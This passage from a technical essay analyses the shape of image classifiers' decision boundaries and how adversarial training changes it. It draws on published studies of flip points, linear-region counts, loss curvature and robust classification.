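where i is the predicted class, j is another chosen class, and the s values are softmax probabilities. The constraints restate the definition of the pairwise decision boundary. Attacking an image and then bisecting also gives a point that satisfies them, but in whatever direction the attack happened to take. Here the search covers all directions.

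In one of their examples, an attack that minimised the loss for "plane" within a distance of 0.5 ended 0.494 away from the image, although the closest flip point was 0.178 away. The line to the adversarial image crossed the boundary well before its end, and its direction differed from that of the closest flip point by 12.7 degrees. If the boundary were flat there, the line would cross it at 0.178/cos 12.7°, or about 0.182, so bisection along it would give nearly the true distance.

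The problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a point that is only locally the closest. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary started each search from x itself and compared three optimisation packages with an algorithm of their own. The methods almost always converged to the same point, though interior-point methods found a closer one for fewer than 5% of images. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) describes their own algorithm, which first alters the network so that x is on its boundary. It then restores the original network in small steps, starting each search from the flip point found in the previous step. In the examples in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020), the computation took less than a second on a 2017 laptop.

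The network in the 2019 study distinguishes ships from planes in CIFAR-10. It is fully connected, with 12 hidden layers and 4,000 hidden units in total. For its inputs, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary selected 200 of each image's 4,096 wavelet coefficients, which describe patterns of light and dark at several scales. The units use the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, so the network has no linear regions. It classified 84.05% of the test images correctly.

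### The segment test

If two points p and q lie on the hyperplane w·x = c, so does every point on the segment between them, because w·((1 − t)p + tq) = (1 − t)c + tc = c. With two classes and a flat boundary, both scores would therefore stay at 0.5 along the segment between any two flip points. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary plotted the scores along four such segments and found that they did not stay at 0.5. One plot was consistent with a boundary that bends in a single direction and leaves the whole segment on one side, while the other three were more complicated.

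This rules out an exactly flat boundary. They make the stronger claim, that a hyperplane could not approximate the boundary, when discussing different plots, which follow the scores from an image to its closest flip point. Those plots describe the function away from the boundary, where softmax produces an S-shaped curve even if the logit gap is linear, so they can't show whether the boundary is flat.

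The segments between flip points are the right place to look, but the scores along a segment don't measure its distance from the boundary. Suppose the logit gap changes by 50 per unit of distance. A point only 0.1 from the boundary then has a gap of 5 and a score of 0.993 for one of the classes. On a plot of scores, the segment would seem far from the boundary, even if the two flip points were 10 apart and the whole segment was within 0.1 of the boundary. With a less steep network, the same scores would mean a much larger departure. A more direct measure is the largest distance from several points along the segment to their closest flip points, divided by the segment's length.

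Another of their results is better evidence against a single hyperplane. They drew lines between all pairs of correctly classified ships in the test set, and 11% of the lines left the "ship" region. If the boundary were a hyperplane, the region would be everything on one side of it, and no line between two ships could leave. A corner where several flat boundaries meet can't explain the result either, because there are only two classes. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary emphasize that the region seems to be star-shaped, meaning that some point in it can be joined to every other by a straight line that stays inside. But a region with a flat boundary is star-shaped too, so this isn't evidence against a hyperplane, as the 11% is. That figure doesn't measure how far the lines strayed, and some may have barely crossed the boundary.

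Their distance measurements separate the shape of the boundary from the behaviour of the function. They tested the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary (gap divided by gradient length), computed from the two scores. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, this estimate was about half the true distance. For images further away, it was sometimes a twentieth of the true distance or less. The function is clearly not linear over these distances. Yet when Yousefzadeh and O'Leary followed the gradient's direction until they reached the boundary, they travelled on average only 1.06 times the distance to the closest flip point. (For 7% of the images, the line left the range of valid pixel values first.)

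They warn that the gradient often points well away from the closest flip point, and that the angle tends to grow with the distance. But a moderate angle lengthens the path only slightly: by about 6% for an error of 19 degrees, if the boundary is flat. An attacker who can query the network along a line needs a good direction more than a good estimate of the distance.

### Larger networks and shorter distances

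This network is weak evidence about image classifiers in general. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary could raise its accuracy to nearly 95% by adding flip points to the training data or using more wavelet coefficients, and either change would also alter the boundary they plotted. The network also has only 200 inputs. In the theory of random networks with smooth units, a step of length 1 changes the gradient by roughly 7% for 200 inputs, compared with 2% for CIFAR-10 images. Trained networks may not follow this rule, but a test with 200 inputs is a poor way to find out whether near-linearity appears in high dimensions.

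*Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* (2021) followed the outputs of two much larger networks, both ResNet-50s, over the short distance from ImageNet photographs to the adversarial examples that DeepFool found. The adversarially trained network behaved more linearly over that distance than the standard one, and DeepFool needed fewer steps to fool it. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore differ in how linear they are, so the ship-and-plane network can't represent both.

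The result of the segment test depends on the length of the segment as well as on the network. Flip points near two different photographs may be as far apart as the photographs, while an attack covers a small fraction of that distance. A smooth boundary may bend noticeably between two photographs but negligibly over the length of an attack. A boundary with many small wrinkles would flatten out more slowly as the segments get shorter, so repeating the test on shorter and shorter segments would distinguish the two cases.

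In a network of rectified linear units, the decision boundary is exactly flat within each linear region, so a short segment between two boundary points stays on the boundary if both points are in the same region. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) shows different images that lie on the boundary within the same region. How much we can infer about the boundary from this depends on how large the regions are compared with an adversarial perturbation.

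### Splitting a line into linear regions

Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine algorithm finds every linear region that a line segment crosses. It works through the network one layer at a time. An affine layer, which computes weighted sums plus constants, turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so it needs no cuts. A layer of rectified linear units bends the segment only where the input to one of the units changes sign. If that input is *a* at one end of the segment and *b* at the other, it is zero a fraction −*a*/(*b* − *a*) of the way along. ExactLine computes this fraction for every unit, cuts the segment wherever the fraction lies between 0 and 1, and passes the resulting segments to the next layer.

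The cuts also have to be mapped back to the input line. The network up to the current layer is affine on each piece, and affine functions preserve ratios of distances along a line. A cut halfway along a transformed piece is therefore halfway along the corresponding piece of the input line.

Their worked example has two inputs, a loan applicant's age and income in thousands of dollars, and two rectified linear units that receive

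z₁ = −1.7 × age + income + 3,
z₂ = 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3.

The line runs from a 20-year-old who earns $30,000 to a 30-year-old who earns $50,000. Along it, z₁ rises from −1 to 2 and is zero 1/3 of the way along, while z₂ falls from 4 to −2 and is zero at 2/3. These two cuts divide the line into three pieces, and the network is linear on each. To turn the example into a classifier, we add an output g = max(0, z₁) − max(0, z₂) and approve the loan when g is positive.

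| Fraction of the line | Age | Income ($1,000) | z₁ | z₂ | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| 1/3 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2/3 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

In the middle piece, g rises in a straight line from −2 to 1, so it reaches zero two thirds of the way through that piece, which is 5/9 of the way along the whole line. The decision boundary is exactly at this point. If another rectified linear unit took g as its input, ExactLine would make its next cut at the same point.

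A network with l layers of d rectified linear units each divides the line into at most on the order of dˡ pieces. In practice, most units don't change sign along the line, and the algorithm often takes seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On large ImageNet networks it takes over an hour, mainly because of large max-pooling layers, which pass on the highest value in each small window. Rounding errors can slightly shift the boundaries between pieces.

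In a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" advice that evenly spaced samples had missed. It lay within a longer stretch of "weak left" along one line of head-on encounters.

### Regions between images and adversarial examples

Sotoudeh and Thakur take the linearity hypothesis to assume that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. To test this, they drew a line from each test image to a misclassified version made with the fast gradient sign method, and another to a version with a random perturbation of the same size. They then computed each line's density of regions, which is the number of linear regions it passes through divided by its length.

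For one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird, perturbed by 3%, the density of linear regions per unit length was 212.6 towards the adversarial version, which the network classified as a cat, and 129.5 towards a randomly perturbed version. The original image and the adversarial version are plainly in different regions. If the 3% applies to every colour value and the length is Euclidean, the line between them is about 1.66 long and crosses roughly 350 regions. The slides for *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* report "often thousands" of regions around an image.

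The following table gives the median density along the fast-gradient line divided by the density along the random line, with the middle half of the results in brackets. PGD stands for adversarial training with projected gradient descent. DiffAI, another defence, trains the network using bounds on its output over a whole neighbourhood of each image.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.36 (0.99–1.76) | 1.78 (1.60–2.02) |
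| DiffAI | 0.98 (0.92–1.38) | 1.67 (1.47–2.03) |
| PGD | 1.22 (0.97–1.51) | 1.84 (1.65–2.10) |

On CIFAR-10, a line in the fast-gradient direction typically crosses 1.7 to 1.8 times as many regions as a line in a random direction, regardless of how the network was trained. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that adversarial examples lie in unusually non-linear directions.

They also compared the networks with each other along the same lines. Here a ratio above 1 means a line crossed more regions in the standard network than in the robustly trained one.

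| Comparison | Direction | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ÷ DiffAI | Fast gradient | 3.05 (2.05–4.11) | 3.37 (2.77–4.94) |
| Standard ÷ DiffAI | Random | 2.50 (1.67–3.00) | 3.43 (2.78–4.42) |
| Standard ÷ PGD | Fast gradient | 0.88 (0.66–1.14) | 1.48 (1.22–1.67) |
| Standard ÷ PGD | Random | 0.80 (0.62–1.00) | 1.51 (1.21–1.80) |

Sotoudeh and Thakur summarise these results by saying that both kinds of robust training tend to make networks more linear. Their numbers support this for DiffAI on both datasets and for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. But on MNIST, the adversarially trained network typically crossed more regions than the standard one, by about 14% along fast-gradient lines and 25% along random lines.

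DiffAI may have a large effect because bounds over a neighbourhood are easiest to keep tight when no unit switches on or off within it. Training on such bounds could therefore remove region borders directly. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether fewer regions make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of regions, or something else causes both.

### What a region count leaves out

The counts refute exact linearity, but Goodfellow and colleagues' argument doesn't require it. They also applied the argument to sigmoid networks, which operate mostly in the more linear part of their response curve. Sigmoid networks are smooth and have no linear regions, so if the hypothesis required an image and its adversarial version to share a linear region, it would be false for these networks by definition.

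A count of regions does not measure how much the slope changes from one region to the next. A function whose slope alternates between 0.99 and 1.01 in a thousand pieces, each 0.001 long, stays within 0.00001 of a straight line of slope 1. A function that rises with slope 1 and then falls with slope −1 has only two pieces, but no straight line approximates it well.

A line through the input space of a large network would cross many linear regions whatever the network had learned. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that the average number of regions along a line in a randomly initialised network grows in proportion to the number of units. In their experiments with small MNIST networks, lines through the origin and a training image crossed about as many regions as the network had units, and training changed this number only slightly. The average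 distance from an input to the nearest region border stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For a network with 10,000 units, the average distance would be at most about 0.00015, far shorter than any attack discussed so far.

Hanin and Rolnick suggest that two inputs in the same linear region are unlikely to be in different classes. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found regions that contain more than one class, but these may be uncommon, since some of the averages it reports are as low as 1.012 and 1.116 classes per region. In principle, a network's decision can change along a line that stays within one region, and a line can cross hundreds of regions while the network's slope changes little.

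The higher counts in adversarial directions can also be explained without unusual non-linearity. A unit switches when its input reaches zero, which happens sooner in directions where that input changes quickly. The fast gradient sign method picks a direction that strongly affects the output, and moving in that direction probably also changes the inputs of many units quickly. In the linear model of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the aligned change affected the output about 55 times as much as a random one. If a trained network behaved at all similarly, crossing 1.78 times as many regions would mean crossing only about 1/31 as many per unit of change in the output.

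### Counts compared with deviation from a straight line

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, tested region density against a measure that takes slopes into account. They join the network's outputs at the two ends of a line by straight interpolation, a, and integrate the difference along the line:

absolute deviation = ∫ |f − a|.

They do this for each logit and combine the results into one number. In the loan example, the interpolation from −4 to 2 is −4 + 6t, where t is the fraction of the line covered. The function g matches it in the first third, then rises above it to a maximum difference of 1 at t = 2/3 and returns to it at the end. The difference averages 1/3 over the whole line, or about 6% of the total change of 6, even though the slope of g is 6, 9 and 3 in the three regions.

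Gamba and colleagues measured density and deviation along 1,024 closed paths through slightly shifted copies of training images, using two convolutional networks, VGG8 and ResNet18. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two quantities ranged from −0.15 to 0.27, depending on the network and how they trained it. The number of regions a path crosses therefore barely predicts how much the network bends along it.

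They then gave some training images wrong labels, which forces a network to learn a more complicated function. With 20% wrong labels, the deviation increased on essentially every path in both networks. Region density increased on 95% of the paths in ResNet18 and on practically none in VGG8. In another experiment, they trained increasingly wide versions of ResNet18. The density kept growing with width, but the deviation peaked at the width where the network could just fit all the wrong labels, then fell as neighbouring regions became more alike.

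These paths connect shifted photographs, so the experiments don't show how networks behave along paths to adversarial examples. Absolute deviation also grows with the scale of the logits, which has no bearing on linearity, so dividing it by the total change in the logit gap along the line would better test the linearity hypothesis.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's results suggest that many regions are redundant. They computed integrated gradients, which attribute a prediction to individual pixels by integrating the gradient along the line from a black image to the photograph. On three CIFAR-10 networks, the exact computation needed one gradient per region, an average of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065. With the trapezoidal rule, between 92 and 223 evenly spaced gradients were enough to get within 5% of the exact answer, excluding a few images that needed over 1,000. Either neighbouring regions have similar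 slopes or their differences average out. But an exactly linear function would need only one gradient, so these networks are far from linear over the long distance between a black image and a photograph.

### Measuring the change in slope

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that their initial assumption was stronger than necessary and that a reasonably constant gradient would be enough. They therefore compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient in each region on the way to the adversarial example. The relative error, weighted by region width and averaged over all images, was more than 250%. This is much better evidence than the region count. Two gradients of the same length can have a relative difference of at most 200%, when they point in opposite directions, which means that many of the gradients along the way must have been longer than the one at the start.

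The result fits the very short linear ranges that Szymkowiak and colleagues found in trained encoders. A 3% change in every colour value is about 7.7 grey levels, roughly 25 times the longest median range they measured in random directions. The result is strong evidence against the idea that one tangent plane describes the network throughout the neighbourhood of an image.

It is less clear whether this also refutes the argument about attacks, because an attack along η depends only on the gradient's component in that direction. Suppose the gradient at the image has length 1, and elsewhere on the line it gains a component of length 2.5 at right angles to η. The relative error is then 250%, but the logit gap along the line still exactly matches its tangent approximation. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, gradients can differ in 3,071 directions at right angles to η without affecting this attack.

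The relative error also depends on which gradient is compared. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the gradient at the clean image as the one that the fast gradient sign method uses, which would be the gradient of the loss. That gradient is tiny when the network is confident. With two classes, if g falls from 5 to −1 along the line, the loss gradient becomes about 109 times longer even when g is perfectly linear, so a large relative error would be uninformative. This problem does not arise if they compared gradients of the logits, which are constant within each region. Even then, a few images with almost no gradient at the start could dominate an average of relative errors, so a median would be more informative.

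A more decisive measurement would compare the actual change in the logit gap with the predicted one:

r(t) = [g(x + tη) − g(x)] / [t ∇g(x)·η].

If g is linear along the attack, r(t) is 1 throughout. Where the line crosses the boundary, r is the predicted distance divided by the actual distance. In the loan example, the initial slope predicts a crossing at 2/3, but the actual crossing is at 5/9, so r is 1.2. At the end of the line, r is 1, although the slope differs from its initial value by 50% along two thirds of the line. ExactLine provides everything needed to compute r at every point of a line, and the slope errors alone can't replace r.

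Values of r near 1 all the way to the boundary, on most images and in standard networks of realistic size, would support the linear account of small perturbations despite the hundreds of regions in between. Values far below 1 would mean that the gap shrinks more slowly than the tangent predicts, and that the attack succeeds only because the gap keeps shrinking. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's distance estimates correspond roughly to r values from 0.5 down to 0.05 or less, so their small network would fall well short of 1 even though its gradients point in nearly the right direction.

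Because r describes the function, the shape of the boundary has to be measured separately. *SyReNN*, a code library that Sotoudeh and Thakur's group publishes under the name 95616ARG, extends ExactLine to two-dimensional slices of input space and can trace the boundary exactly within a slice. One could take a slice that contains the attack direction and a direction along the boundary, fit a straight line to the traced boundary over the length of an attack, and compare the boundary's largest departure from that line with the image's distance from the boundary. Random slices would mostly miss the few strongly curved directions that Fawzi and colleagues found, so some slices should include those directions.

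## How adversarial training changes the shape of the boundary

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images, but its effect on the boundary's shape is harder to establish. Some studies report flatter boundaries in adversarially trained networks, while others report more complex ones. These findings can both be right because the studies measure different quantities over different distances.

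### Curvature of the loss near images

The main evidence for flattening comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They fine-tuned an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, with 20 passes through the data for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Starting from a trained network helps separate the effect of the adversarial examples from other differences between training runs.

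They then measured how the loss ℓ(x) curves as the pixels of an image x change. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix H with 3,072 rows and columns, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss in 3,072 perpendicular directions. The whole matrix is expensive to compute, but its product with a single direction z needs only two gradients:

Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h.

The finite step h captured changes over a small neighbourhood. On average over 100 test images, the original network had a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. After fine-tuning, the large ones were far smaller.

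A comparison of attacks supports this result without relying on H. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each colour value may change by up to 4/255.

| Attack | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one step) | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

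A twenty-step attack is far more effective than a one-step attack against the original network, because the gradient changes along the way. The fine-tuned network is harder to fool, and the extra steps gain only four points against it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plot the boundary itself in slices through input space, each spanned by the boundary's normal and a random direction. The boundary looks flatter in these slices after fine-tuning, but random slices mostly miss the few strongly curved directions.

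*Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword*, by Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, reports DeepFool results for the standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s discussed earlier. DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation, moves the input to where that approximation puts the boundary, and repeats until the class changes. It needed perturbations of length 0.209 for the standard network and 3.618 for the adversarially trained one, about 17 times as long. It took a median of four rounds on the standard network and two on the adversarially trained one, so the linear approximation was more useful for the second network even though the boundary was much further away.

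They also tried attacks that use only the predicted class. Two of these, HopSkipJump and GeoDA, estimate the boundary's normal from many queries, and GeoDA assumes that the boundary is nearly flat. With the same number of queries, the two attacks found perturbations of about the same length for the standard network, but GeoDA found much shorter ones for the adversarially trained network. This is indirect evidence that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, though the attacks may differ in other ways. Because both attacks use only the predicted class, changes in the logits or the loss that leave the boundary in place can't explain the result.

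### Why a curved loss can make an image easier to fool

To explain why low curvature might help, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss around an image by a quadratic function. With two classes, the network gets the image wrong once the loss has risen by some amount c. A change r raises the loss by

∇ℓ(x)·r + ½ rᵀHr.

Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed positive, and u the corresponding direction, with length 1. Write A for the length of the gradient and B for |∇ℓ(x)·u|, the gradient's component along u. A change of length α can raise the loss by at most Aα + ½να², so no attack succeeds until this reaches c. An attacker who moves along u, with the right sign, raises it by Bα + ½να², so some attack succeeds once this reaches c. Solving the two quadratic equations puts the length of the shortest successful change, ‖r*‖, between two limits:

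(A/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/A²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (B/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/B²) − 1).

The limits below are for A = 1, B = 0.5 and c = 1, the values that they use for illustration.

| Largest curvature ν | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

For a fixed gradient, higher curvature makes the network easier to fool on that image because the loss rises faster as the attack proceeds. But even if the loss is exactly linear, a change of length 0.1 is enough to fool the network when the gradient has length 10, and that is shorter than any change in the table. Adversarial training alters both the gradient and the curvature, so we can't use the bound to work out how much of the added robustness comes from each.

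### Training for low curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore tried to lower the curvature without training on adversarial examples. Penalising the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H would do this, and that sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random normal vectors z. To save computation, they used a single direction for each image, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1, because the gradient tends to point in a strongly curved direction. Their regulariser, CURE, adds a multiple of

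‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

to the ordinary loss. They fine-tuned standard CIFAR-10 networks with it for 20 passes through the data, then attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent within 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from earlier work.

| Network and test images | Standard training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
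| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE reaches 83% to 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. A regulariser can raise measured accuracy without improving robustness, by making gradients useless to the attacker, so the WideResNet was also tested with longer attacks and with one that uses no gradients. Accuracy was 41.1% after 100 steps and 44.5% under the gradient-free attack, so these tests show no sign of the problem. The figures are still upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them. When Croce and Hein re-tested published defences with AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), robust accuracy was lower than first reported in all but one case, and by more than 10% in 13 of 49.

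Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, got a similar result on a larger scale. They trained networks to keep the loss close to linear around the training images and reached 47% robust accuracy on ImageNet against perturbations of up to 4/255, a record at the time.

These experiments are good evidence that a nearly linear loss around the images contributes to robustness and is not just a side effect of adversarial training. They are weaker evidence about the shape of the boundary, which depends on curvature in the directions that run along it. CURE measures how the gradient changes along a direction that points roughly towards the boundary, so it mainly makes the loss rise more linearly on the way there.

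### When robustness needs an extra fold

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones argue in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* that robustness can require a more complex boundary, meaning one with more flat pieces. Their argument is about the data, so it applies to any classifier.

In a plane, a horizontal line at height 0.2 separates a cat at (0, 0.4) from dogs at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). If the classifier must also label every point within 0.4 of the cat as a cat, no straight line works. One of those points is (0, 0), which lies midway between the dogs, and any straight line with both dogs on one side has every point between them on that side too. A curved boundary can still meet this requirement, because the cat is 1.08 from each dog and circles of radius 0.4 around the three animals don't overlap.

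For a dataset whose images each have d input values, Kienitz and colleagues take each image together with its d nearest neighbours from another class. A hyperplane can separate any d + 1 points, however they are labelled, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. Kienitz and colleagues then find the closest point to the image that is a weighted average of the neighbours, with weights that are positive or zero and add up to 1. If the classifier must give this point the image's class, no single hyperplane can separate the two classes. R* is the smallest distance from any image to such a point. They compare R* with half the smallest distance between two images of different classes, which is the largest radius at which neighbourhoods around images of different classes can't overlap.

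| Dataset | Half the smallest distance between classes | R* |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |

For CIFAR-10, perturbations of length 0.578 to 1.375 are therefore small enough for robustness to be possible in principle but large enough to require an extra fold somewhere. The threshold is conservative, because a straight boundary fails at half that distance if the neighbours need protection too, as in the plane, where no line stays more than 0.2 from all three animals. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, R* is larger than the first figure, so the argument is inconclusive.

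The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 allows changes up to 1.74 long, well above 0.578. But it limits each colour value separately, and the change that leads to the weighted average may exceed that limit. The argument also requires few folds. Among 450,000 combinations of a training image and another class, only 132 have a weighted average within 1.375 of the image. If the threshold is instead half the distance from each image to its nearest neighbour, the number rises to 26,608, or 5.9%.

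The argument depends on the weighted average belonging to the image's class. On CIFAR-10, Kienitz and colleagues found that most of the 132 averages are strongly blurred and show no recognizable object. They argue that training for robustness at this distance then amounts to adding wrong labels. Adversarial training assigns the image's label to every perturbed version within the budget, whether or not that version still belongs to the class.

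Kienitz and colleagues tested the 132 averages on thirteen published robust models and on networks of the same designs that they had retrained without any defence. In the four pairs reported in the main paper, the robust models classified the average the same way as the original image in 79% to 94% of cases, compared with 50% to 62% for the undefended networks. They conclude that robust models learn more complex boundaries.

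If a network classifies the neighbours correctly but gives their weighted average the image's class, its boundary can't be a single hyperplane. By this test, the undefended networks also have folded boundaries in at least half the places examined. The robust networks have folds in more of those places if they classify the relevant neighbours correctly, which is less certain because robust training usually lowers accuracy. The experiment doesn't count flat pieces anywhere else or measure how sharply the boundary folds.

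### Data that no hyperplane classifies robustly

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, reach a stronger conclusion by assuming more about the data. They suppose that each input is a combination of a few patterns from a long list, plus noise:

x = Mz + ξ.

The columns of M are d orthogonal patterns, z gives the amount of each pattern in the input, and ξ is the noise. Only about k of the d entries of z are nonzero, with absolute values between 1/√k and 1. The correct class is the sign of w*·z, where the entries of w* all have similar absolute values. Without noise, a hyperplane separates the classes perfectly.

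Let d = 3,072 and k = 18, with no noise. Let each pattern be a single coordinate and each entry of w* be 1, so that the class is the sign of the sum of the coordinates. If the 18 active coordinates are each about 0.24 or −0.24, the sum is typically about 1 or −1. When the sum is 1, an attacker can bring it to zero by subtracting 1/3,072, or about 0.00033, from every coordinate, which is a change of length only 0.018.

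A non-linear classifier can defend against this by ignoring every coordinate smaller than 1/(2√k), here 0.12, and adding up the rest. The same attack now changes the sum by only 18 × 0.00033 = 0.006, because the 3,054 inactive coordinates stay below the threshold. An attacker who follows the gradient has to shift the active coordinates by 1/18 each, a change of length 0.24. The shortest attack instead pushes two of the positive active coordinates just below the threshold, so that the classifier ignores them, and shifts the other 16 by 0.033 each, a change of length 0.21. The thresholded classifier is therefore about 12 times as robust as the linear one, although both give the same answers on clean inputs. In general, Allen-Zhu and Li show that no linear classifier withstands perturbations of length around 1/√d, while the thresholded one withstands any that are much shorter than 1/√k. Rectified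 linear units can provide such a threshold.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that polynomials of any fixed degree also do no better than chance under small perturbations of this kind of data. Gently curved boundaries such as spheres and paraboloids therefore can't replace a threshold any more than hyperplanes can.

In their theorems about training, ordinary training of a two-layer network already produces thresholded units that each respond mainly to one or a few patterns, but each unit also responds slightly to all the others. Clean inputs contain few patterns and hardly trigger this extra response, whereas a perturbation that contains a little of every pattern triggers it strongly. Adversarial training removes the extra response while changing the weights only slightly. So in this model a robust boundary can't be a hyperplane, but the standard network's boundary isn't one either, and the theorems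 don't show that adversarial training adds folds.

The result also depends on the data. Allen-Zhu and Li note that for some data, such as well-behaved Gaussian clusters with linear labels, ordinary training already gives the best possible robustness. To support their assumptions, they rebuilt images from the first-layer features of an adversarially trained AlexNet, using at most about 4% of the features on average. However, real images have much more structure than a short list of independent patterns, and the proofs are for two-layer networks in very high dimensions.

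### Curvature across the boundary and along it

The measurements of the loss don't contradict these arguments, because the loss can be strongly curved where the boundary is flat. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the correct class's logit minus the other's. Let p be the probability of the correct class, K the matrix of second derivatives of g, and v a direction of length 1. The curvature of the loss along v is

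vᵀHv = p(1 − p)(∇g·v)² − (1 − p)vᵀKv.

The first term comes from the softmax function and is present even if g is exactly linear. Suppose a standard network's logit gap falls linearly from 10 at the image to 0 at a distance of 0.2, and an adversarially trained network's gap falls linearly from 3 to 0 over a distance of 1. The slopes are 50 and 3. On the boundary p is ½, so the loss's curvature perpendicular to the boundary is a quarter of the squared slope, which is 625 for the standard network and 2.25 for the adversarially trained one. The loss is about 278 times as curved in the standard network, even though both boundaries could be flat.

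If v runs along the boundary, ∇g·v is zero and the first term vanishes. Comparing the second term with the earlier definition of boundary curvature gives

κ = −vᵀHv / ‖∇ℓ‖.

The curvature of the boundary is therefore the curvature of the loss in that direction divided by the length of the gradient. If adversarial training made both ten times smaller, the boundary would curve as much as before. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured H at the images rather than on the boundary, and did not divide it by the gradient's length.

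They also measured the average cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction of the loss, which rose from 0.43 to 0.90 after fine-tuning. If the logit gap were exactly linear, this cosine would be 1, since all the curvature would come from the softmax term. The remaining curvature thus seems to lie mostly across the boundary, which fits with a logit gap that has become more nearly linear.

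The loss around an image can become flatter without the boundary moving. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (ICLR 2026), Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) multiplied the last-layer weights of a standard ResNet-18 by factors of up to 100. Apart from any constant terms, this multiplies all logits equally and leaves the boundary where it was. But it flattened the loss around the images so much that accuracy under projected gradient descent rose from 0% to 93%. The rescaled networks were no more robust, because adversarial examples made for the original network still fooled them every time.

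Their theory is about flatness with respect to the last layer's weights. They call the measure relative sharpness, and for a single input it equals

‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖²,

where w stands for the last-layer weights, pⱼ for the probability of class j, and φ for the features that reach the last layer. When the network is confident, every pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is close to zero and the loss is flat. During an attack, sharpness rose to a peak as the image crossed the boundary, then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong class. They call this flat region the "uncanny valley". The formula produces such a peak wherever two classes tie, however straight the boundary is.

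Walter and colleagues prove that a perturbation of length δ raises the loss by at most aSδ² + bδ³, where S is the relative sharpness and a and b depend on the network's size and on how fast its features change with the input. As S approaches zero, the bδ³ term remains, so the distance over which flatness guarantees a small loss approaches a limit. They conclude that flatness gives only local robustness, and that robustness over larger distances requires the loss to curve sharply away from the data.

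The bound alone does not prove this, since the network may be robust beyond the guaranteed distance, but simple arithmetic also supports it. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 2.75 apart. If a network keeps a logit gap of at least 3 within a distance of 1.2 of each image, the gap has to fall from 3 to −3 over the remaining 0.35. That requires an average slope of 17, compared with 2.2 if the gap fell evenly from one image to the other. The function must therefore be nearly level around the images and steep between them. However, it is steep in the direction that crosses the boundary, so the boundary itself could still be a flat sheet halfway between the two images.

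Sharpness in the weights is a poor guide to the boundary's shape. Walter and colleagues repeated their measurements on an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The loss stayed nearly constant over distances about 20 times as long as in the standard network, but curvature in the weights was slightly higher (1.0, against 0.6). They attribute this mainly to the robust network's lower confidence. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.85 between robustness and a different measure of flatness in the weights, across many adversarially trained models. The two findings are compatible, and neither measures how the boundary bends in input space.

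### Flat near images, folded between them

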